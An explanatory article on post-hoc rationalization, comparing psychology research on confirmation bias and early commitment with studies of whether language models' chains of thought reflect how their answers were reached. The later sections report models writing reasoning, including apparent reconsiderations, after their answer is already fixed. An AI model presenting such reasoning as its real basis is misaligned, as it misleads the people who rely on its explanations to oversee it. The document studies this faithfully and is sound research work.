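# Post-hoc rationalization after early commitment in human and machine reasoning

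## What it means to decide first and give reasons afterwards

Post-hoc rationalization means reaching an answer first and then giving reasons that played no part in reaching it. Psychologists have documented it in people for decades. More recently, AI researchers have looked for something similar in language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many of these models now write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and readers tend to take the steps as an account of where the answer came from.

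Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes human rationalization as rational action in reverse. A person acting rationally starts from beliefs and desires and works out what to do. If he wants to live and believes that a man threatens his life, for example, he shoots the man. A person who rationalizes shoots first, then infers from having shot that the man must have been a threat. That conclusion may be correct. Identifying what went wrong, if anything did, requires separating several things that usually occur together.

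### One hiring decision

A manager interviews two people for a job that involves running a budget, Ruth in the morning and Owen in the afternoon. Ruth went to the same university as the manager, and they get on at once. By lunch, nothing Owen could plausibly do would put him ahead. The manager has reached *commitment*, the point after which an answer no longer changes, or changes only in response to much stronger evidence than it would have taken before. The manager may not have told anyone, or even noticed that this has happened.

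The manager marks Owen down for a year's gap in his employment. Ruth has the same gap, but the manager attributed it to a healthy taste for travel. This is *confirmation bias*, which means seeking evidence for a favoured answer, or giving it more weight than equally strong evidence against it. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) uses the term for handling evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand".

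The manager could read the gap unevenly without wanting Ruth, just because she expects her to be good. If she also wants Ruth, perhaps because she would enjoy having a fellow graduate in the office, and that wish biases her weighing, psychologists call it *motivated reasoning*. Kunda (1990) argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* that people who aim to be accurate use the beliefs and strategies they think most appropriate, while people who aim at a particular conclusion use those that seem most likely to produce it. But they can reach the conclusion they want only to the extent that they can build a justification that looks reasonable. If Ruth had arrived drunk, the manager probably could not have justified hiring her because they went to the same university. In papers on language models, the same phrase means reasoning written towards an answer that a hint or training has fixed, and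 doesn't imply that the model wishes for anything.

The personnel department now asks for a memo, and the manager writes that Ruth was stronger on budgets. If this is true but played no part in the choice, the memo is a post-hoc rationalization. If she writes, and sincerely believes, that Ruth once ran a budget of a million when Ruth never did, the memo contains a *confabulation*, a false fact or false reason that someone sincerely offers to account for a choice. The two can overlap. "I chose her for her budget skills" gives a false reason for the choice, so it is also a confabulation if the manager believes it. Applied to a language model, "confabulation" covers only the falsehood, because readers can't judge sincerity from a transcript. Two related terms describe what can happen after a choice. *Choice-supportive bias* is holding to an option, or rating it higher, because one has already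 chosen it, and *choice blindness* is failing to report that someone has swapped one's choice for the rejected option.

Reasons given after a decision can still be good reasons. *Justification* concerns whether reasons support an answer, while rationalization concerns whether they produced it. Bondy and Carter observe in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones, which do not make it false. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a case that Keith Lehrer devised to test the concept. A superstitious lawyer believes his client is innocent of murder because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated argument that shows the client's innocence, and he recognizes that it does, but the case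 is so grisly that the argument would never have convinced him without the cards. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, holding that the lawyer does not know his client is innocent if his belief rests on the cards alone. On either view, a juror who reads the argument has a good justification for believing the client innocent but does not learn why the lawyer believes it.

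A reason found after a decision is not necessarily a rationalization. In *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposed that a person rationalizes a belief when she tries to justify it, comes to accept some justification as her grounds, and the belief's causes are "very different" from those grounds. In one of his examples, a news vendor gives a woman a $20 bill instead of a $1 bill, and she justifies keeping it by recalling that his papers were sometimes wet. A reader objected that a scientist can justify a theory with evidence that played no part in her first accepting it, and that nobody would normally call this rationalization. Schwitzgebel replied that once she accepts a proper justification as compelling, it becomes a new cause sustaining the belief. That seems right, and it makes the timing of a reason less important than whether the belief now depends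 on it.

### How a language model writes its reasons

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and everything it has written so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *CausalFlip* (2026) sets this out formally. The output is a single sequence z, with the reasoning s first and the answer y after it. Given a question x, its probability is a product with one factor per token:

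p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) · …

The answer comes after the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect it. But every factor, including those for the answer, is conditioned on the question x, so the model can get the answer from the question without using the reasoning.

A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text a model writes on the way to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras to get 13, adds the three sides and answers 30. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well). *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the chain reflects what produced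 the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, a faithful chain must identify the factors that mattered and how they combined, but it need not report every internal computation.

A conclusion's position in a text is weak evidence of when the writer reached it. A human essayist can end with a conclusion she held from the start, and a model has processed the whole question before it writes its first word, so it may already have an answer by then. To find out when an answer was available, researchers need evidence beyond the text, and they have three main tools for getting it.

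A model's *activations* are the numbers its layers compute at each token. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property from them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose, using only its activations up to some point in the reasoning. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

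The third tool, *forced answering*, needs no access to activations. The researcher interrupts the chain of thought and makes the model answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence by adding a phrase asking for the final answer, then recorded the answer and its probability. If a chain has forty sentences and the forced answer stays the same from the twelfth onward, the model had committed by the twelfth. Commitment here refers only to what the model would output if stopped, and does not imply resolve or feeling.

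### Three causal pictures and a test

In the first picture, the manager uses reasons to reach an answer, scoring both candidates on a sheet, adding up the columns and hiring whoever comes out ahead. In the second, the manager settles on an answer and then comes up with reasons for it, as with the memo.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) formalizes the second picture. The model samples an initial hypothesis given the question, h₀ ~ P(· | q). It then samples each reasoning token given the question, that hypothesis and the reasoning so far, Rₜ ~ P(· | q, h₀, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁), and answers based on the question and the finished reasoning. Reasoning tokens that agree with h₀ are more likely than tokens that contradict it. This is an idealization, and we shouldn't expect a real model to have a separate step for sampling h₀.

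The third picture is a mixture, in which an early answer biases the reasons but the reasons still change the answer somewhat. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) gave the example of someone who pencils in an estimate of 65 and ends at 55 after a biased analysis, when an unbiased analysis would have produced 45.

One way to test whether an answer rests on the reasons given for it is to ask whether the answer would change if the reasons did. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a similar idea in philosophy, the dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. With a model, the experimenter can edit the reasons. If the triangle's third side is changed from 13 to 16 in the written working, a model that relies on its working will give the perimeter as 33 instead of 30.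 A model that still answers 30 reached that answer some other way.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, ran a version of this test across many models and tasks, building on *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024), which had sorted the possible causal structures. They replaced the written reasoning with random reasoning and, separately, added a wrong suggestion to the question. When GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, did three-digit multiplication, random reasoning cut its accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%, while the suggestion had no significant effect. This fits the first picture, in which the answer depends on the written steps. On nine-digit addition, random reasoning lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.4%, but a wrong suggestion lowered it to 82.6%. There the written steps look like an explanation of an answer the model reached without them. The causal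 picture therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

The first picture fitted 30% of model-task combinations for ordinary models and 63% for reasoning models. Fu and colleagues sorted these combinations by statistical significance on a few hundred questions each, so "no effect" means an effect too small to detect. They expect that most models actually mix reasoning and explaining, since every token can depend on all the earlier ones.

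The test can mislead in both directions. A reason can support a conclusion and still fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle that could hold it up alone. All five legs support the table, but it would stand without the middle leg or without the other four. Similarly, if a model can reach 30 both by its written working and by a shortcut, its answer will appear not to depend on the working. Something that is not a reason can also pass the test. Alvin Plantinga imagined a man who sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. He would not believe this without first believing that he sees Sylvia, but that first belief is no part of his evidence for the second. Likewise, random text in a chain of thought may disrupt a model's answer even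 if the original text was not a reason for it.

Editing the reasons shows whether the answer depends on them, but it can miss reasons written to suit an early answer. In the formal model with the initial hypothesis h₀, the final answer comes from the question and the reasoning, so swapping the reasoning will probably change the answer. The reasons therefore pass the test even though the model wrote them to suit h₀. To detect this, researchers have to change the early answer and see whether the reasons change. They can do this by steering the model or, from outside it, with hint tests, which plant a cue in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it.

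### Why the order matters

Yudkowsky's essay describes an imaginary auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp are imperfect evidence of which one. A clever arguer sells his services to the higher bidder, who owns box B. He writes at the bottom of a blank page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and none that favours A. A curious inquirer first lists all the signs on both boxes, then works out the probabilities and writes at the bottom that B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

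The two pages may look much alike, but they are evidence of different things. If the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different number. The arguer's conclusion depended on who paid more, and once he had written it, nothing he added higher up the page could improve its connection with the diamond's location.

A conclusion reached before the arguments for it is worth as much as the method used to choose it. One contribution to *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to the essay, considers how good physics, a mother's advice, a Ouija board and other methods are for choosing a conclusion.

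Suppose a reasoner picks A or B before arguing for either, and picks correctly 80% of the time whichever is right. It picks A with probability 0.8 if A is right and 0.2 if B is right, so a pick of A is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely if A is right as if B is right. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. An observer who thought the options equally likely, at odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 4 to 1 after seeing the reasoner pick A, which is an 80% probability that A is right.

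Now the reasoner gives the observer three persuasive pages in favour of A. Suppose it can write equally persuasive pages for whichever option it has picked, right or wrong. Then the pages have a likelihood ratio of 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the observer should still be 80% confident in A. An observer who takes the pages as further support and moves to 95% has counted the pick as evidence twice.

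Real reasoners are seldom equally good at defending right and wrong answers. If this one makes a persuasive case 90% of the time when its pick is right and 60% when it is wrong, a persuasive case has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the odds from 4:1 to 6:1, or about 86%. Failure to make a persuasive case is more informative, with a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, which lowers the odds from 4:1 to even. A one-sided case can also contain facts that are new to the reader, who can reason from them while allowing for what the writer left out. Yudkowsky meant his parable as a caution about one's own thinking and warned against using it to dismiss opponents, since it is still probably daytime when a clever arguer points out that the sun is shining.

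Committing early is not in itself an error. In Cushman's example, an infant pulls back from a ledge by instinct and only afterwards comes to believe that heights are dangerous. The belief did not cause the movement, but it is true and useful the next time. Early answers from language models are often right too. Boppana and colleagues used their probes to stop models once the answer looked settled. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly calls for recall, this cut token use by up to 80% while accuracy stayed about the same.

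Committing early is a problem when there is more to learn. If the reasoner at 4 to 1 for A then finds evidence that is eight times as likely under B as under A, the odds on A should fall to 1 to 2, making B the better bet. A reasoner that has already committed to A may keep answering A and explain at length why the new evidence does not count.

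## How people weigh evidence once they lean towards an answer

People can start interpreting evidence to favour an option well before they choose it. In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) asked participants to choose between two restaurants and rate how far each piece of information favoured one over the other. They compared these ratings with a control group's. If the control group thought the two dessert menus were about equally good, for example, but people leaning towards restaurant A rated A's as better, the difference would be *predecisional distortion*, which is the tendency to evaluate new information in favour of whichever option is ahead at the time. Russo and colleagues found it both in people who started with a preference and in people who formed one while deciding.

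People who lean towards an option tend to rate information in its favour, probably not just because they have noticed something good about it. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews an experiment in which some of the information about two apartments was identical, such as that both had "tasteful, newly renovated interiors". Participants still rated this information in a way that favoured the apartment they were leaning towards.

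The bias in any single rating is fairly small. In *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013), 60 people read online posts about a laptop and decided whether to buy it. Before they decided, their ratings shifted towards the option they favoured by an average of 6.09 points on a 100-point scale. Afterwards, the average shift was 3.91 points. This difference could easily be due to chance, but *Predecisional distortion of product information* (Russo, Meloy and Medvec, 1998) also found more distortion before a decision than after one, by a factor of about two.

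Small biases add up when each one helps the same option. According to DeKay, reordering the same facts to change which option people lean towards at first typically moves the share who choose an option by 20 to 30 percentage points. In an experiment that Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) describe in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, about 70% of participants chose the brand that the researchers had put ahead at the start.

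The distortion seems to favor whichever option is currently ahead, even if it wasn't the one people preferred at first. When Russo, Meloy and Medvec gave people information strong enough to change which brand was ahead, the distortion shifted to favor the new leader. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the distortion. Russo (2018), in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, reports that paying people to be accurate made it worse, apparently because the prospect of money put them in a good mood. People also have almost no idea how much they distort information. When researchers explained the bias to participants and asked how much it had affected the decision they had just made, their guesses had essentially no correlation with the actual amount.

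The most likely cause is a desire for consistency. *The Goal of Consistency as a Cause of Information Distortion* (2008) reports that this goal causes the effect, based on experiments that primed different goals without participants noticing. Someone who thinks A is the better restaurant is more comfortable if A's dessert menu also seems better. Russo points out that Bayesian reasoning requires the prior belief and the new evidence to contribute independently. If the odds on A are 2 to 1 and the dessert menus are equally good, the odds should stay at 2 to 1. Someone whose preference for A leads her to treat the menus as 1.5 times as likely if A is better than if B is moves to 3 to 1, because she has counted her preference as new evidence.

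### After a choice

Once people have made a choice, they also become less responsive to later evidence. Bronfman and colleagues (2015), in *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, showed this with numbers and with simple visual judgements. In the number task, participants saw eight numbers and said whether the average was above or below 50, then saw eight more and estimated the average of all sixteen. On other trials, they pressed the space bar at the halfway point instead of making this judgement.

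The researchers drew the second set of numbers independently of the first, so making a correct choice halfway through was no reason to discount the later numbers. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, reanalysed these data along with data from a similar task using moving dots. Later evidence counted for less after participants made a choice, but not after they only pressed a button, so the judgement caused the change rather than the interruption or the finger movement.

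A general loss of sensitivity would make people respond less to evidence both for and against their choice. Confirmation bias requires them to favour evidence that supports it, and Talluri and colleagues had already found this in their 2018 paper, *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*. Ten people watched a cloud of moving dots and said whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. They then watched another cloud and estimated the average direction of the two. They gave the later cloud more weight than the earlier one if it agreed with their choice, and less if it disagreed.

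Participants' estimates separated neighbouring directions better when the later cloud agreed with their choice. A fixed clockwise shift in every estimate after choosing "clockwise" could not produce this pattern, though some participants may have had such a shift as well. If two clouds move at 10 and 20 degrees from the line, a fixed shift of 5 degrees turns these into 15 and 25, which are still 10 degrees apart. Multiplying by 1.2 instead gives 12 and 24, which are easier to tell apart, while multiplying by 0.6 gives 6 and 12, which are harder. The researchers found the same pattern in the number task, with 21 people.

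### A model of selective weighting

The idea carries over to beliefs if we replace angles with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds on an answer. Log-odds of 0 mean even odds, and positive numbers favour the answer. Independent pieces of evidence add together on this scale. Let L be the current log-odds on the chosen answer and e the strength of a new piece of evidence, positive if it agrees with the choice and negative if it doesn't. Then

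L_new = L + g₁e if the evidence agrees with the choice

L_new = L + g₂e if it disagrees

where g₁ is greater than g₂. An unbiased reasoner has both equal to 1.

Suppose someone picks an answer at even odds and then receives evidence worth +1, −1, +1 and −1 in log-odds. An unbiased reasoner would end at 0, where she started. Someone who weights evidence for her answer by g₁ = 1.2 and evidence against it by g₂ = 0.6 would move to 1.2, 0.6, 1.8 and finally 1.2. She would end up 77% confident (odds of about 3.3 to 1), although the evidence favours neither side. Her two weights average 0.9, which is below 1, so she also has the general loss of sensitivity that Bronfman and colleagues found.

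She can still change her mind, but the opposing evidence has to be more than twice as strong as the supporting evidence to move her away from her answer at all. Further evidence, even if evenly balanced, makes her more overconfident, because each additional pair of +1 and −1 adds 0.6 to her log-odds. Ten pairs in total would bring her to log-odds of 6, or odds of about 400 to 1.

The same rule describes predecisional distortion if "agrees with the choice" becomes "agrees with whichever answer is ahead". If the odds start even and the first item counts at face value, because nothing is ahead yet, the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 ends at 1.0, which is 2.7 to 1 in favour. The sequence −1, +1, −1, +1 ends at 2.7 to 1 against. This shows why order matters so much in the consumer experiments, although the model is too crude to predict anyone's actual confidence.

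### Confidence and the brain

The weight people give to evidence probably varies. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) argue that it depends on how sure people are. Confidence and accuracy normally rise together, so the researchers tried to raise confidence alone. They showed participants dots moving left and right at the same time, then increased the number moving in both directions, adjusting the mixture so that participants were right equally often. This made participants slightly more confident on average. Those whose confidence rose more also tended to show a larger drop in how often they changed their minds, with a correlation of −0.69 among 28 people.

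After the initial decision, participants always saw more dots moving in the correct direction, so anyone who had made a mistake got evidence that could correct it. In a separate group of 25, the researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, to track how the evidence for left or right built up. After a confident choice, supporting evidence built up faster, while opposing evidence had almost no effect. In the model above, this would mean that g₂ is close to zero, the value at which no amount of evidence would change a person's mind.

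Some reluctance to abandon a confident choice is reasonable, because a person who saw strong evidence the first time should start closer to her original answer and need more contrary evidence to change it. Rollwage and colleagues separated this difference in starting point from the rate at which people took in new evidence. Confidence affected both, but only its effect on the rate is clearly a bias.

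In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the brain fails to register opposing evidence or registers it but doesn't use it. Thirty people each saw a sequence of twelve small discs in slightly different positions and estimated the centre of the distribution they came from. After six discs, they had to say whether the centre was left or right of a line. The researchers measured how much activity in the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that is involved in locating things, revealed about each disc's position, and how much of that information informed the person's final estimate.

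Brain activity carried about as much information about discs that contradicted the choice as about discs that agreed with it, but the information from contradicting discs had less influence on the estimate. People whose brain activity showed a larger gap in influence between the two also tended to show a larger bias in their behaviour.

This is encouraging because people might still be able to use evidence that their brains have recorded. Park and colleagues suggest that deliberate effort or incentives could counteract the bias, though they didn't test either. But the statistical support for equal encoding after a choice was weak, although the data leaned, if anything, towards better encoding of the contradicting discs. The bias also affected only the two discs shown right after the choice, which together took 0.3 seconds, so the same process may not explain why a politician ignores ten years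 of bad economic figures.

### Bias without a preferred answer

Participants in these experiments had no personal stake in which way the dots moved, and Rollwage and colleagues paid them for accuracy. So the bias doesn't require motivated reasoning.

People may favour evidence for an answer they chose because they want to have been right, but Park and colleagues found a similar bias when people had made no choice. In some trials, participants instead received a cue halfway through that pointed to the correct side 75% of the time. They then favoured evidence that agreed with the cue, though less strongly than when they had chosen for themselves. Pride seems unlikely to explain this, since the cue wasn't their own judgement. Making the choice oneself strengthens the bias, but having an answer seems to be enough to cause it. If so, a language model's lack of a stake in an answer is no reason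 to expect it to weigh evidence evenly.

### Looking for evidence

In the studies described so far, people received the same evidence and weighed it differently. Outside the laboratory, people also choose what to look at, and Chaxel and colleagues found that this choice became biased later than the weighing did. Before deciding whether to buy a laptop, their participants were about equally likely to pick positive sources whether they were leaning towards buying (38%) or against (36%), although they were already distorting what they found. After deciding, buyers picked positive sources 57% of the time and non-buyers 30%.

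Chaxel and colleagues think that people can tell when they are searching one-sidedly and know it's a bad idea, but can't tell when they are distorting evidence. Their participants did rate one-sided search as undesirable. Once a decision is made, looking for supporting information can't make it worse, so people have less reason to hold back. For searches after a decision, Chaxel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 91 studies in which people chose 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one. Several other experiments have found biased search before a final decision, but most of these asked people to state a preliminary decision, which may have made them feel committed. Chaxel and colleagues only asked which way people were leaning, using an unmarked slider.

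People search for evidence unevenly even when they can still correct a mistake. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) asked participants which of two patches contained more dots, then gave them several seconds to look at either patch before answering again. The best strategy is to look at both equally, since only the difference between them matters. Participants looked longer at the patch they had chosen, especially when they were confident, and the longer they looked at it, the less likely they were to change their minds.

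The extra looking alone doesn't seem to have made people stick to their answer. When the researchers controlled the viewing times, showing one patch for three times as long as the other on most trials, the link between viewing time and changes of mind disappeared. Perhaps people have to direct the search themselves for it to affect them, as Kaanders and colleagues believe, or perhaps people who were going to stick to their answer anyway just preferred looking at it.

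### Premature closure in diagnosis

In medicine, *premature closure* means that a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, examined 100 cases of diagnostic error, 33 of which involved a death. Errors in thinking contributed to 74 of the cases, and premature closure was the most common of these errors.

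These figures cover only mistaken diagnoses, so they don't measure how often doctors who settle early are right, which is presumably most of the time. Reviewers who already know that a diagnosis was wrong may also find it easy to say that the doctor should have kept looking.

DeKay reviews studies in which physicians chose between two diagnoses as information about a patient came in. The physicians undervalued evidence for the diagnosis they thought less likely, but only slightly overvalued evidence for the one they favored. Consumers choosing between apartments or between backpacks did both about equally. The difference may be because medical training teaches doctors to rule out competing diagnoses, or because doctors are cautious about accepting the leading one.

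Surprisingly, physicians ended up either giving more weight to the later information or showing no effect of order. DeKay suspects that the design produced this result, because the researchers asked one question after the first three items together but two or three questions after each of the opposing items, which may have drawn attention to the opposing items. Physicians do distort evidence as they receive it, but these experiments don't establish that this distortion causes premature closure in a hospital.

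Telling people to keep an open mind may not help much. In *Diverging Decisions*, a comparison of jury verdict procedures, mock jurors distorted new evidence to fit their existing beliefs even after they were warned not to. They did so more when they were confident in the verdict they favoured. If a court then asks jurors to explain their verdict, the reasons they give may be biased in the same way.

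### When is it reasonable to doubt opposing evidence?

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes the best-known experiment on biased weighing. In it, 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better, a tendency called *biased assimilation*. Both sides also reported that their views had become more extreme, so the same mixed evidence had apparently driven them further apart.

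It makes sense to be suspicious of a study with a surprising result, such as a paper reporting that smoking prevents lung cancer. That justifies how people rate the studies, but not the more extreme views.

Good reasoning can lead a reader to rate studies that support her view as much sounder than studies that oppose it. Suppose she is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and each study of the question has a 60% chance of being sound. Sound studies report the truth, and the rest are equally likely to report either answer. By Bayes' rule, she should think that a study supporting her view has a 73% chance of being sound, and a study opposing it a 23% chance.

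But a study of this kind reports the truth 80% of the time, counting lucky coin flips, so it is four times as likely to report a given result if that result is true as if it is false. That ratio doesn't depend on what the reader believed beforehand. One study multiplies her odds by four and the other divides them by four, so she should still be 90% sure. If she finishes at 95%, she has used her opinion twice, once as her starting point and again to discount the evidence against it. More complicated assumptions about who produces bad studies can make some divergence reasonable, but a low opinion of the opposing study isn't enough.

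The divergence itself is also in doubt, because Lord, Ross and Lepper relied on people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found that readers rated studies they agreed with as more convincing, but found little sign of polarization when they compared attitudes measured before and after reading. People may notice that an article annoyed them more reliably than they notice whether it changed their minds. The uneven ratings are therefore better supported than the polarization, and they are also easier to defend as rational.

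### Why committing might be efficient

In *Benefits of Commitment in Hierarchical Inference*, Qiu, Luu and Stocker (2020) used simulations to test how settling on one interpretation and ignoring the others affects a reasoner's estimates. Committing this way made estimates worse overall, but better when the interpretation was unlikely to be wrong. The benefit was larger when noise corrupted the information late, for instance while the reasoner was holding it in memory.

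For example, suppose you are 90% sure that a friend parked 10 metres to the right of an entrance, and the only other possibility is 10 metres to the left. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is 8 metres to the right, where there is certainly no car. If you commit to "right" and go to 10 metres, you find the car nine times out of ten, but the average squared error rises from 36 to 40 because you are 20 metres off when you are wrong. Committing barely raises the error at 99% confidence, from 3.96 to 4, but raises it sharply at 60%, from 96 to 160.

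Suppose that you have to remember your estimate while you walk around the building. You may not remember a precise figure accurately, but "right" is easy to remember and is enough to get you back to 10 metres. Committing loses information about your uncertainty, but what remains is easier to remember. Rollwage and colleagues mention that ignoring conflicting evidence may also protect a decision when that evidence is noisy or misleading.

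This defence works only if people commit when they are likely to be right. Rollwage and colleagues' participants held on to their answers most firmly when they were most confident, which is sensible as long as confidence goes with accuracy. But the experimenters raised confidence without raising accuracy by adding dots, and the people whose confidence rose most became less willing to correct their mistakes.

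## When a language model's answer stops changing

Asking people for a judgement halfway through a task makes them less responsive to later information, so an experimenter can't find out what someone thinks at that point without affecting the rest of their reasoning. Forced answering avoids this problem with language models, because the researcher can interrupt a copy of the chain of thought and leave the original unchanged.

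### Cutting a chain of thought short

The method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In one of the paper's questions, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to choose what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four TVs. It multiplied 0.3 by 0.24, got 7.2% and picked option D.

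To test whether the working mattered, the researchers deleted all of it and asked the model for the answer. They then restored the working one sentence at a time, asking again after each addition and recording whether the answer matched the one the model gave with the complete chain. If the model picks 7.2% with no working, it didn't need the working, but if it picks 7.2% only after the multiplication is restored, it probably did.

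Lanham and colleagues tried this with a 175-billion-parameter chatbot on eight multiple-choice tests, where the chains averaged four sentences. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems like the one about the Huhulians. A chain can change many answers without improving accuracy much. On a logic exam, early answers differed from final ones more than on any other test except algebra, but the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

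Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model's answer is already the same before the reasoning starts, but they point out that such reasoning could still be faithful. A model might multiply 0.3 by 0.24 internally and then write out the same multiplication. The written version would accurately describe how the model got the answer, even though it came too late to affect that answer.

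### A probe, a forced answer and an outside reader

A forced answer shows what the model would answer at a given point, but not whether someone reading the chain could already tell. Boppana and colleagues therefore compared three ways of predicting a model's eventual answer from an unfinished chain: a probe, a forced answer, and a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini read the text so far and either named the answer the first model had settled on or replied that it couldn't tell. They studied DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

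On MMLU-Redux, which tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were good predictors from the beginning, while the outside reader became one only later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning, meaning that a model goes on writing as if it were undecided when its activations already strongly indicate an answer. The experiment does not show that the model was writing for an audience, although the term suggests one.

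On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the probe, forced answers and the reader all started near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose at each stage of the chain. For R1, the average difference between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, or 0.505 and 0.010 with forced answers in place of the probe. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker, at 0.435 and 0.227. Because the measure compares rates of improvement, it would also be zero if the probe stayed ahead of the reader by a constant margin.

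Model size mattered too. Boppana and colleagues tested four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. On MMLU-Redux, a probe could predict the full R1's answer almost from the start of the chain, but for the smallest model the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half. A large model may retrieve a fact that a small one has to work out. DeepSeek also built the smaller models on a different base model, so size may not explain the whole difference, and the three with 7 to 32 billion parameters behaved much alike. But Lanham and colleagues had also found that larger models wrote less faithful chains on most of the tasks they tested.

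Reasoning models often write things like "wait" and go back over a step, which would be misleading if the answer had never been in doubt. In 215 of 522 chains that R1 wrote for MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. About 2.0% of the steps in these chains were reconsiderations, sudden realizations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps usually reflect real uncertainty. In their summary, they write that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in chains where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. That claim is too strong, because the steps were still about half as common in the confident chains as in the others.

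The steps where a model reconsiders in writing also don't reliably mark when its answer changes. On MMLU-Redux, R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the written change of mind seemed to come before the shift. The results also depended on how many steps ahead the researchers looked, so the order of events is unclear.

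### The last change of answer

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the last point where it changed. In Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens.

These averages combine very different tasks. On multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's forced answer often flipped briefly, say from C to B and back to C, so Datta and colleagues also calculated their results with short flips smoothed out. After this smoothing, the answer changed in about 1% of cases where the model had to pick a software tool, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 77% of mathematics problems with numerical answers. With more mathematics problems and fewer tool choices, the model's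 answers would have appeared to change much more often overall. On three harder tests, the answers changed more often, but 32% to 67% of the reasoning still came after the last change.

Scalena and colleagues looked at the model's confidence as well as its answer. In chains from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. The largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest jump the *commitment boundary*. Its position depended more on model family than on task difficulty. It typically came 13% to 23% of the way through the chain for Google's Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

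Before the boundary, the models sometimes became fairly confident in an answer other than their final one and then dropped it. When gpt-oss-20b tried the same mathematics problem several times, it tended to consider the same wrong answers at similar points, so these detours were probably not random. Chains with a detour were more than twice as long as chains without one.

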